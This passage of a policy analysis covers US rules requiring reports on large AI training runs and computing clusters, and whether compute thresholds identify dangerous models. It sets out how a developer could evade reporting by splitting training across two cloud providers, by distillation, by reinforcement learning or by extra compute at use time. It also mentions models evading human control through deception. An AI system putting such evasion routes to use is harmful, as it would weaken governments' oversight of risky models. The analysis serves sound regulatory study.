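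The bill also doesn't show whether Skarvik trained one huge model or a thousand small ones, but network traffic can help distinguish the two. When a company trains one large model, its chips repeatedly work for a few seconds and then exchange results. The provider's switches carry a steady, rhythmic flow of data among thousands of chips for weeks, with little traffic to the outside internet. The customer also occasionally saves a very large file, a copy of the model to return to if something breaks. When a company uses the same chips to answer chatbot users, small groups of chips instead work independently, and traffic rises and falls with the users' day.

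Encryption hides what the chips send each other but not how much they send or when. Power use is another sign of a large training run, because the chips tend to speed up and pause together. A provider can observe the least when it rents out whole physical machines, because the customer then controls the operating system and can block monitoring software. But the provider still runs the building's power supply and usually its network.

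These signs can be misleading. Weather simulations also require thousands of chips to communicate constantly, though they often use more precise numbers than AI training does. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, can look partly like serving users because many of the chips are generating answers. These measurements also don't show what the model can do.

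### Splitting the job between two providers

Skarvik could make its training much harder to recognize by using two cloud companies. It could train on both at once, or start with one and move to the other halfway through.

| | One provider | Two providers at once | Move after 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips each provider sees | 32,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Days each provider sees | 90 | 90 | 45 |
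| Operations each provider sees | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Traffic between providers | None | Frequent, very large transfers | One large transfer |

Training on both at once is technically difficult. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and each training step takes about eight seconds. If the two halves exchange a two-byte update for every parameter after each step, they must send two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Skarvik would need much faster links, or a training method that exchanges updates only once every few hundred steps. Either way, both cloud companies could notice the regular transfers.

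Switching providers halfway through training is far easier. The saved model, including the extra numbers that the training software keeps for each parameter, takes up roughly 14 terabytes. Skarvik could send it over the same link in under twenty minutes and resume training. The first provider would see a customer leave after 45 days, and the second would see a new customer arrive with a large file, neither of which is unusual.

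In principle, splitting the job would not remove the duty to report. The first requirement of the temporary test concerns the compute the model needs, not the share one provider supplies, so both companies could have to report if they knew about the whole run and the cluster requirement was also met. In practice, neither would know unless Skarvik told them. The proposal doesn't require providers to ask customers about other providers, and Commerce could not add the halves together without a report on either. A lower threshold of 10^25 would cover both halves, but it would also cover many more customers.

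The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted to let providers rely on customers' own certificates about their models. That would work well for the split job if the certificate had to state the total compute from all providers, which only the customer knows. But a customer could lie, and a provider should not be able to rely on a certificate describing a small model while billing for 69 million chip-hours. The most sensible rule would probably let providers trust a certificate unless their own records contradicted it.

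### What happened to the proposal

Commerce had not finalized its 2024 proposal by early December 2026, and a final version does not appear close. Commerce classed the proposal as a significant rule, so a final version would normally go through White House review before publication. The cloud proposal was not on the government's list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, on December 4, 2026.

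It is less clear whether Commerce still plans to finish its 2024 proposal on foreigners' use of American clouds. Federal agencies publish an agenda of their planned rules, usually twice a year. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists the Bureau of Industry and Security's entries in the spring 2025 agenda at the proposed, final and completed stages, and the 2024 proposal is not among them. An entry titled "Cloud Computing Products and Services" is a different rule, meant to protect Americans from foreign clouds. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that it concerns cloud services from companies under the control of foreign adversaries.

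The same firm's summary of a later agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, also covers long-term, completed and withdrawn rules. The cloud proposal is not in any of these groups, but the firm selected rules that affect trade and may have omitted the proposal. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three important actions for the Bureau, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones.

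None of these records shows that Commerce withdrew the proposal or issued a new version. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Comments on Export License Exemption Paperwork* describes a newer rule on remote access to advanced chips, which requires companies that send chips to certain data centers to check who controls their customers. That rule covers chip exports and does not appear to revive the 2024 reporting duty. The proposal looks abandoned in practice, but no source confirms its formal status, and an agency can leave a proposal unfinished for years without announcing that it has given up.

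The reporting duty has a weaker legal basis than the identity checks. Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, which removed the temporary test, the instruction to write the reporting rule, and the passage letting Commerce use the President's emergency powers for that rule. The 2021 cloud order was not revoked. Trump's notice of March 24, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) continued the hacking emergency and listed that order among the steps taken to address it.

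Commerce could therefore still finalize identity checks under the 2021 order. It could probably extend them to customers of foreign resellers, because the order covers anyone who leases or subleases an American cloud service. But the order doesn't mention AI training. Commerce might argue that training reports help it investigate foreign hackers, but that would be a weak argument for a customer like Skarvik, whom nobody suspects of hacking. A new order from the President would be a much safer basis for requiring training reports, though Commerce would still have to decide which models the reports must cover.

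## What did the 2023 order make AI developers report?

The cloud proposal covered only foreign customers. Biden's order of October 30, 2023 dealt with American developers separately, in sections 4.2(a) and (b), under the Defense Production Act. Before Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the Commerce Department had sent companies one mandatory survey and proposed one rule, which it never finalized.

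### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives five conditions for a "dual-use foundation model", and a model must meet all of them:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
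- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order doesn't define "broad data", but the term presumably means data such as text from across the web, rather than a collection of chest X-rays. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next word in a sentence, so people don't need to label examples. Because of the word "generally", a model still counts if its developer later trains it on human ratings.

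The size condition is vague because the order doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's parameters or only the ones it uses for each token. The condition about contexts excludes a chess program, however strong, but includes a chatbot that can write code and answer questions about chemistry.

The order gives three examples of dangerous tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. The third is a danger from the model itself rather than from its users. The list is not exhaustive, so Commerce could have added other tasks.

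The order required reports on training that had not started, so it applied to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. It used amounts of computing power to determine which models qualified.

### What the reports had to cover

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from these companies "on an ongoing basis". It also covered companies that had only shown an intent to develop such a model. The reports had to include:

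- current and planned training, and the physical and digital security protecting it
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company has done to make the model safer

Red-teaming means looking for a system's flaws, for instance by trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to grow anthrax. The order gave NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

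The 2023 order's wording did not clearly require developers to run any tests. A company that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no results to report, while a more careful company might have had to report something alarming. The Commerce Department would also have depended on each company's own account. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the 2023 order did not encourage developers to share the models themselves with the government before selling them.

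The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including individuals and universities, to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. A company that rented out all its chips and trained no models itself would still have had to report.

### The temporary thresholds

The order told Commerce to define the models and clusters that would trigger these reports, and to update the definitions regularly. In the meantime, Commerce had to require reports for:

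| What | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The cluster threshold is high, but a cluster that reaches it can train a reportable model quickly. At full speed, it would take:

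10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

At a more realistic 40% of full speed, training would take about 29 days. Reports on clusters would therefore have shown the government who could train such a model within a month, even if they had no plans to.

An American developer that spent a year training a model on a smaller cluster would still have had to report the model, though not the cluster. A foreign cloud customer could have avoided a report on its model by training slowly on fewer chips.

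Biological sequence data means strings of letters representing DNA, RNA or proteins. The threshold for these models is a thousand times lower, and the cluster above could reach it in about 17 minutes at full speed. It also fits badly with the order's own definition. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1.67 trillion training tokens reaches 10^23 operations:

6 × 10^10 × 1.67 × 10^12 ≈ 10^23

That model has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model, and it only handles proteins, so it is hardly useful in a wide range of contexts. But the temporary test covered "any model" above the threshold, so Commerce would probably have required a report anyway.

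### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before Commerce's 90-day deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the plan the same day at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024) reports that the companies would have to tell Commerce when they started training high-powered models. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) explains that they would also have to provide information about their safety testing.

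BIS could send the survey without first writing a rule. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and BIS has used it for years to send questionnaires to industry. The survey was therefore binding on the companies that received it, unlike the two sets of rules Commerce proposed in 2024.

Little is known about who answered. When Biden signed the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that it would cover companies like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. BIS later referred to "companies that completed the survey", so at least some did, but it does not appear to have named them or said how many there were. The Act protects confidential answers, and frontier developers would have wanted theirs kept secret. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the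 government learned anything new from the survey.

### Quarterly reports under the 2024 proposal

In September 2024, BIS proposed to replace the single survey with regular reports. Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024) describes the earlier survey as a pilot. The proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), applied to "covered U.S. persons", a group as broad as the US persons in the cloud proposal. They would have to email BIS every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The email would start an exchange with fixed deadlines:

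| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of planned training runs and clusters | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days, repeated until it is complete |
| Answer requests for clarification | 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension |
| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | Each of the next seven quarters |

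Ostrander AI, a fictional developer, plans to start a large training run on September 1. Its April 15 notice must cover everything planned until October 15, so it has to mention the run. If BIS sends its questions on April 25, Ostrander must answer by May 25, and the government knows about the run more than three months before it starts.

But a company's plans can change between reports. If Ostrander has no such plan on July 15 and decides a week later to start training on August 1, its next notice isn't due until October 15. With a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second, it could finish training by the end of August and release the model before telling BIS anything. Requiring companies to report within a few days of deciding to train would have closed this gap, but it would have created more work for those whose plans change often.

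BIS's questions would have covered the order's three subjects, plus "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. This fourth subject would have let BIS ask about almost anything. BIS presented it as one of the order's requirements, but it is not in section 4.2(a). BIS could still have relied on the Act itself, which gives the President wide discretion over what to ask.

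The proposal is also unclear about late test results, which is a serious gap in a rule about dangerous models. Suppose Ostrander answers all of BIS's questions in May, trains its model in September, and discovers in December that the model can help build a biological weapon. According to the proposal's introduction, a company would have to report any "additions, updates, or changes" to its earlier answers. But the draft regulation lets a company confirm each quarter that it has no training runs or clusters to report, and does not mention new test results. Ostrander's lawyers could therefore argue that it had nothing to report in January.

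### A new definition of a large cluster

BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and left biological models for a separate survey, which it does not appear to have issued. It changed the definition of a cluster in three ways.

The draft regulation raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. BIS didn't explain why, but common network equipment for AI clusters ran at 200 or 400 gigabits per second, so the change would have excluded clusters with older, slower links. The draft also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in a single data center, so a company that connected several neighboring buildings with fast enough links might have had to count them as one cluster.

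Finally, BIS specified that owners should measure the maximum speed "without sparsity", which rules out the zero-skipping behind Nvidia's highest advertised speeds. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cites an Nvidia data sheet that gives the H100 chip a speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. That figure includes sparsity, and the speed without it is half as high. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold therefore doubles:

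- with sparsity: 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips
- without sparsity: 10^20 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 chips

But BIS did not specify which number format to use. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would bring the total back to about 50,500 chips. An owner with 70,000 H100s still could not tell from the draft whether to report.

### Fifteen companies at most

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all of them were "well-resourced technology companies". The zero is odd because BIS had already sent these companies a mandatory survey. BIS may have been keeping their answers confidential, or very few companies may have exceeded the thresholds. BIS also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold.

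It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarter, roughly two weeks of work for one person. That seems reasonable for a quarter in which nothing changes, but it is probably too low for a company that has just finished a new model and has to describe its security and test results to the government, with lawyers checking the report. Even so, the reports would have cost very little compared with a training run.

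The public had 30 days to comment. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS asked BIS to also let individual employees and outsiders report voluntarily. This would have helped with one of the proposal's main weaknesses, which was that BIS would hear only what each company chose to tell it. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

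### Is this what the Defense Production Act is for?

Opposition began before the first deadline. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) describes a campaign by the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against Biden's use of the Act. In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states argued in a letter to Raimondo that the reporting rules had no legal basis.

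At a House subcommittee hearing on the order in March, the chair, South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, asked what handing over test results had to do with defense production, according to the House transcript. She called the use of the Act "executive overreach" and, "quite frankly, illegal". She also objected that the new powers had no natural end, because AI is not a temporary emergency.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made a narrower argument at the same hearing. In *Chilson Testimony*, Chilson (2024) accepted that the President could lawfully order many of the other actions, including the government's efforts to gather information and manage its own use of AI. But he thought section 4.2 misused the Act by imposing new obligations on private companies. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he told the subcommittee the section would let the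 government monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production.

BIS answered this argument in its September proposal. It said that companies that make military aircraft, spying equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. BIS argued that the government therefore needed to know who was developing such models, whether it should help them, whether the models were reliable enough for weapons, where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS also said it needed the results of tests of whether models could help with biological weapons or hacking, because the defense industry has to prepare for enemies who use AI in these ways.

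The Act's text gives BIS a good deal of support, because section 705 covers studies of the defense industry and the Act defines national defense to include homeland security. The order also used one of the Act's milder powers. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act in a 2026 dispute over AI safety guardrails, Lawfare contrasted Biden's use of it to gather information with the far stronger power in Title I to compel companies to take government work.

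In June 2026, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. That also makes it much harder to argue that frontier models have little to do with defense. A government that depends on a few companies for these models has an obvious reason to ask how well those companies protect them.

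The critics have a stronger case about how far the questions went and how long they would continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) ordinary surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, production and finances. In one survey, BIS examined how much American industries rely on older types of chips from Chinese companies. In another, which Newsroom America reported in November 2026, it will ask roughly 500 manufacturers what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry. Both surveys concern a specific supply problem. Under the AI proposal, BIS would have questioned at most 15 companies four times a year, with no end date, partly about harm that their products might do to the public.

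BIS's argument about preparing for enemies could justify questions to the makers of almost any dangerous product. The Act also requires the government to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, which would be difficult if the inquiry is permanent and includes "other information". But section 705 lets the President require reports and record-keeping, and doesn't limit him to asking once. A court would probably have upheld the survey of January 2024. The quarterly rule was more vulnerable to a legal challenge, and BIS could have strengthened it by dropping the fourth subject and explaining how each remaining question would help it assess the defense industry. No court ruled on either before Trump revoked the order.

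### An old law that keeps expiring

The Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Mace overlooked in objecting that the reports would never end. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950 and has let it lapse at least twice in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. If BIS had finalized its rule, the notice due on October 15, 2025 would have come during the second lapse. Companies could have argued that they didn't have to send it, although section 705's two-year extension might have defeated that argument.

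Presidents of both parties have evidently found it useful to define national defense broadly under the Act. The Trump administration has been using it heavily. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has drawn on a $1 billion fund to pay for energy projects, including $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. The Act is due to expire again on December 11, 2026.

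Some critics of Biden's order wanted Congress to narrow the Act. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that companies might invest less if a President could decide that any industry was loosely related to defense. The new limits in the House bill to renew the Act until 2031 mainly concern Title I, which the President could then use only in a declared disaster or emergency. The main changes that the Congressional Research Service lists would not restrict surveys of industry.

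### What ended on January 20, 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. According to Crowell & Moring, the new White House criticized Biden's approach to AI regulation as "onerous" and smothering, and dismissed safety concerns as "hand-wringing". Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In it, he told his advisers to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order, according to the Federal Register.

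The revocation ended the order's instructions to collect reports on training, weights, red-team tests and large computing clusters. It also ended the temporary thresholds and Commerce's duty to replace them. BIS never finalized its proposal to require quarterly reports, so companies had no such filings to stop. The proposal would now need substantial rewriting because it takes its purpose and most of its questions from the revoked order.

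Trump did not revoke the legal power behind the survey. BIS's proposal cites the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegates the President's powers under the Act to Commerce and other departments. Both remain in force, at least until the Act expires. BIS could therefore send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new order from the President, as it is doing with manufacturers that use 3D printing. The 2024 answers should also remain confidential, because the Act, not Biden's order, protects them.

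## Do computing thresholds pick out the dangerous models?

Biden's 2023 order and Commerce's 2024 developer proposal both used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models developers had to report. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the number arbitrary. Most defenders of compute thresholds claim only that they are a convenient way to choose which models to examine more closely, not that a model becomes dangerous at exactly that point.

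### Why count operations?

Training compute is one of the few things about a model that a government can learn before the model exists. In April, Ostrander AI can estimate the compute for a model it will train in September from the planned number of parameters and tokens. Its engineers have to do this anyway to work out how many chips to book. The company can't yet know whether the model will be good at hacking.

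Large training runs are also hard to hide, since they use tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and cost over $100 million. Small developers can't afford runs that large, so they avoid the paperwork. At $2 per chip-hour, a university lab with $5 million could rent 2.5 million chip-hours on H100s, enough for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is less than 4% of the threshold.

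*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to spot in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the threshold as an "initial filter", and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers compute most useful for finding models that need further evaluation. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a model's abilities are an imperfect guide to its risk, and compute is an even less direct one. The paper concludes that compute should not directly determine high-stakes decisions, such as whether a company may release a model.

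Catching some harmless models is acceptable in a first filter, because their developers only have to file a report. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, since there may be no second check.

### How many models exceed 10^26?

Most leading developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI calculates it from the number of chips and the length of training where it can, and otherwise estimates it from test scores. When it tried the test-score method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

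Epoch AI's list of large models, from about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations but only two with estimates above 10^26. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so only Grok-3 was clearly above 10^26.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast rapid growth in the total number of models above 10^26:

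| End of year | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Median | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 2026 | 12 | 24 | 38 |
| 2027 | 27 | 47 | 81 |
| 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |

The same method gave 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found.

The forecast for 2026 may be too high. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

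Other companies may be training larger models, so this doesn't settle the count. But it is strong evidence against the threshold, because one of the world's leading AI companies would not have had to report most of the models it released this year under the 2023 order's temporary test. If the two models that Commerce restricted in June 2026 were among them, the test would have missed models that the government considered risky enough to restrict. Reports under the separate threshold for computing clusters might still have shown that Anthropic had the means to train such models, but only if a single cluster was large enough.

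The threshold can also catch unremarkable models. Redwood Research observed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which had the largest pretraining runs it knew of, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. It added that GPT-4.5 was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, and that OpenAI had probably not yet got the most out of it.

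### The same ability from less compute

Developers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so they need less and less compute to reach a given level of performance. In a study of 231 language models, Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

About 38 months passed between the 2023 order and December 2026. At Epoch AI's central rate, that is 4.75 halvings:

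2^4.75 ≈ 27

10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

A model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would therefore need about 3.7 × 10^24 today, roughly what the university lab could buy with its $5 million. The range is wide, from about 5 × 10^23 operations if the requirement halves every five months to about 1.5 × 10^25 if it halves every 14 months. Epoch AI's study also measured how well models predict text, which may not reflect how well they can help with a cyberattack.

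Epoch AI points out that a regulator with a fixed threshold will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to watch the few companies at the frontier, but catching every model that can help someone make a biological weapon requires lowering it as training becomes more efficient. The 2023 order seems to have had both aims, which no single threshold can meet for long.

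A possible fix is to use "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A model trained today with 3.7 × 10^24 operations would then count as 10^26. But each company has its own secret methods, and a regulator would have to learn how efficient they are, which would require far more information than a count of operations.

### Four ways around the threshold

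A developer can also get a capable model below the threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Suppose Ostrander has a model with a trillion parameters write a trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training:

- generating the answers: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24
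- training the small model: 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23

The total is about 2% of the threshold. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but it may still be as good as last year's best models. A rule could add the large model's training compute to the total. This would work if Ostrander had trained both, but if it had bought the answers from another company, it probably wouldn't know the figure.

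Reinforcement learning after pretraining should count toward the threshold in principle. Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal defined training broadly enough to include it, and any new rule should explicitly add the stages together so that companies can't treat them as separate runs. But reinforcement learning can improve a model with less compute than further pretraining would take. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 likely took less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on this later training, using a smaller model. Epoch AI's earlier list gives a rough estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5. If that is right, neither model would have triggered a report.

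Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it think for longer or run many attempts. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this undermines laws that assume progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs. Imagine that an attacker runs a thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model for a day, each writing 50 tokens per second:

1,000 × 50 × 86,400 × 2 × 10^12 ≈ 8.6 × 10^21 operations

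That is less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold, and none of it is used for training. A thousand copies of a model searching for software flaws could still do a lot of damage.

Finally, a company can defeat a cloud report by spreading its training over several sites, as Skarvik Labs showed when it moved to a second provider halfway through training. This matters much less for a developer's report, because the developer knows the total computing used.

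| Method | Threshold for developers | Threshold for cloud customers |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training | Defeated | Defeated |
| Distillation | Defeated, unless the larger model's compute counts | Defeated; the provider rarely knows where the data came from |
| Reinforcement learning | Weakened; the operations count, but fewer are needed | Weakened further; the work can look like serving users |
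| Extra computation during use | Defeated; only training counts | Defeated; only training counts |
| Training at several sites | Works for models, but may miss a cluster split between sites | Defeated if the sites belong to different providers |

The cloud threshold is the weaker of the two because even an honest cloud company can report only what it sees, whereas a developer can report how it made the model.

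### Perplexity, OpenAI's proposed measure

OpenAI's leaders want to measure the results of pretraining instead of the compute it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed on November 22 that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, engineers give a model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

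log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives each correct token. This average is also called the pretraining loss. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. If the average is 0.99, the perplexity is e^0.99, or about 2.7, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options.

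OpenAI tests its models on its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), which summarizes Pachocki's figures, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used these data to measure how the pace had changed, fitting two straight lines to the scores of 13 models (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and between five and six months at the new one.

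The exact ratio depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different test data.

If OpenAI achieved this mainly with better methods, compute thresholds are becoming outdated even faster than Epoch AI's older study suggests. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up all at once by combining larger runs with the research it had accumulated in the meantime. A compute threshold can detect larger runs. The published scores don't include training compute, so it is hard to tell how much better methods and larger runs each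 contributed.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger for reports, because it improves whether a company uses more chips or better methods. Engineers can also track it during pretraining, before the model is finished. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed it as a basis for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

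Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought using loss as a limit had three drawbacks.

Kaplan's best objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal score of overall ability, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reproduces the figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

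He also thought companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. For instance, a developer might hold back some code from pretraining and teach it later. Finally, he worried that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

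The ability scores come from a competitor's private measure, but other evidence suggests that loss and ability can diverge. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four ability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems before answering. Yet according to Techkoll's account of a METR note, two broad ability indexes show no break when OpenAI's loss suddenly improved in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that some models use long answers better than others, which can raise test scores without changing the loss much.

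Kaplan's worry about cheating matters less for a reporting rule than for a limit, because a company has much less reason to fake a score to avoid paperwork than to avoid having to stop training. But perplexity would be useless for cloud companies, which can't test their customers' models. Developers would also need a common set of test data that stayed secret, because a model trained on that data would score far too well.

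### Counting a company's spending

A rule could require any company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research to report on all its most capable models. It would cover a large developer however efficiently it trained each model, and the developer could not escape it by moving work between data centers or into reinforcement learning. Companies already record their spending, and auditors know how to check it. The rule could also cover company-wide matters, such as how well a company protects its model weights.

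The obvious weakness of a spending threshold is that it could miss a small company that builds on someone else's work. Ostrander could spend $20 million adapting a powerful model with published weights and stay far below the threshold. The rule would also cover a maker of driverless cars that spends billions on AI but has no model that could help with a biological weapon. Large companies might move spending to partners or subsidiaries, so the rule would have to count all their spending together. Since a cloud company knows only what a customer spends with it, a spending threshold would be a poor basis for reports on foreign customers.

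### Testing for dangerous abilities

The most direct way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is to test it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes an experiment in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helped. This kind of test applies regardless of how much computing the developer used, so it could catch distilled models and others that compute thresholds miss. The June 2026 order similarly uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities.

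Developers can fully test a model only after training it. By then, a thief could copy the weights, and the company may already be using the model internally. Testing partly trained versions can give an earlier warning, though reinforcement learning near the end of training may add abilities that those versions lacked. Someone may also make the model more capable after the test by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer.

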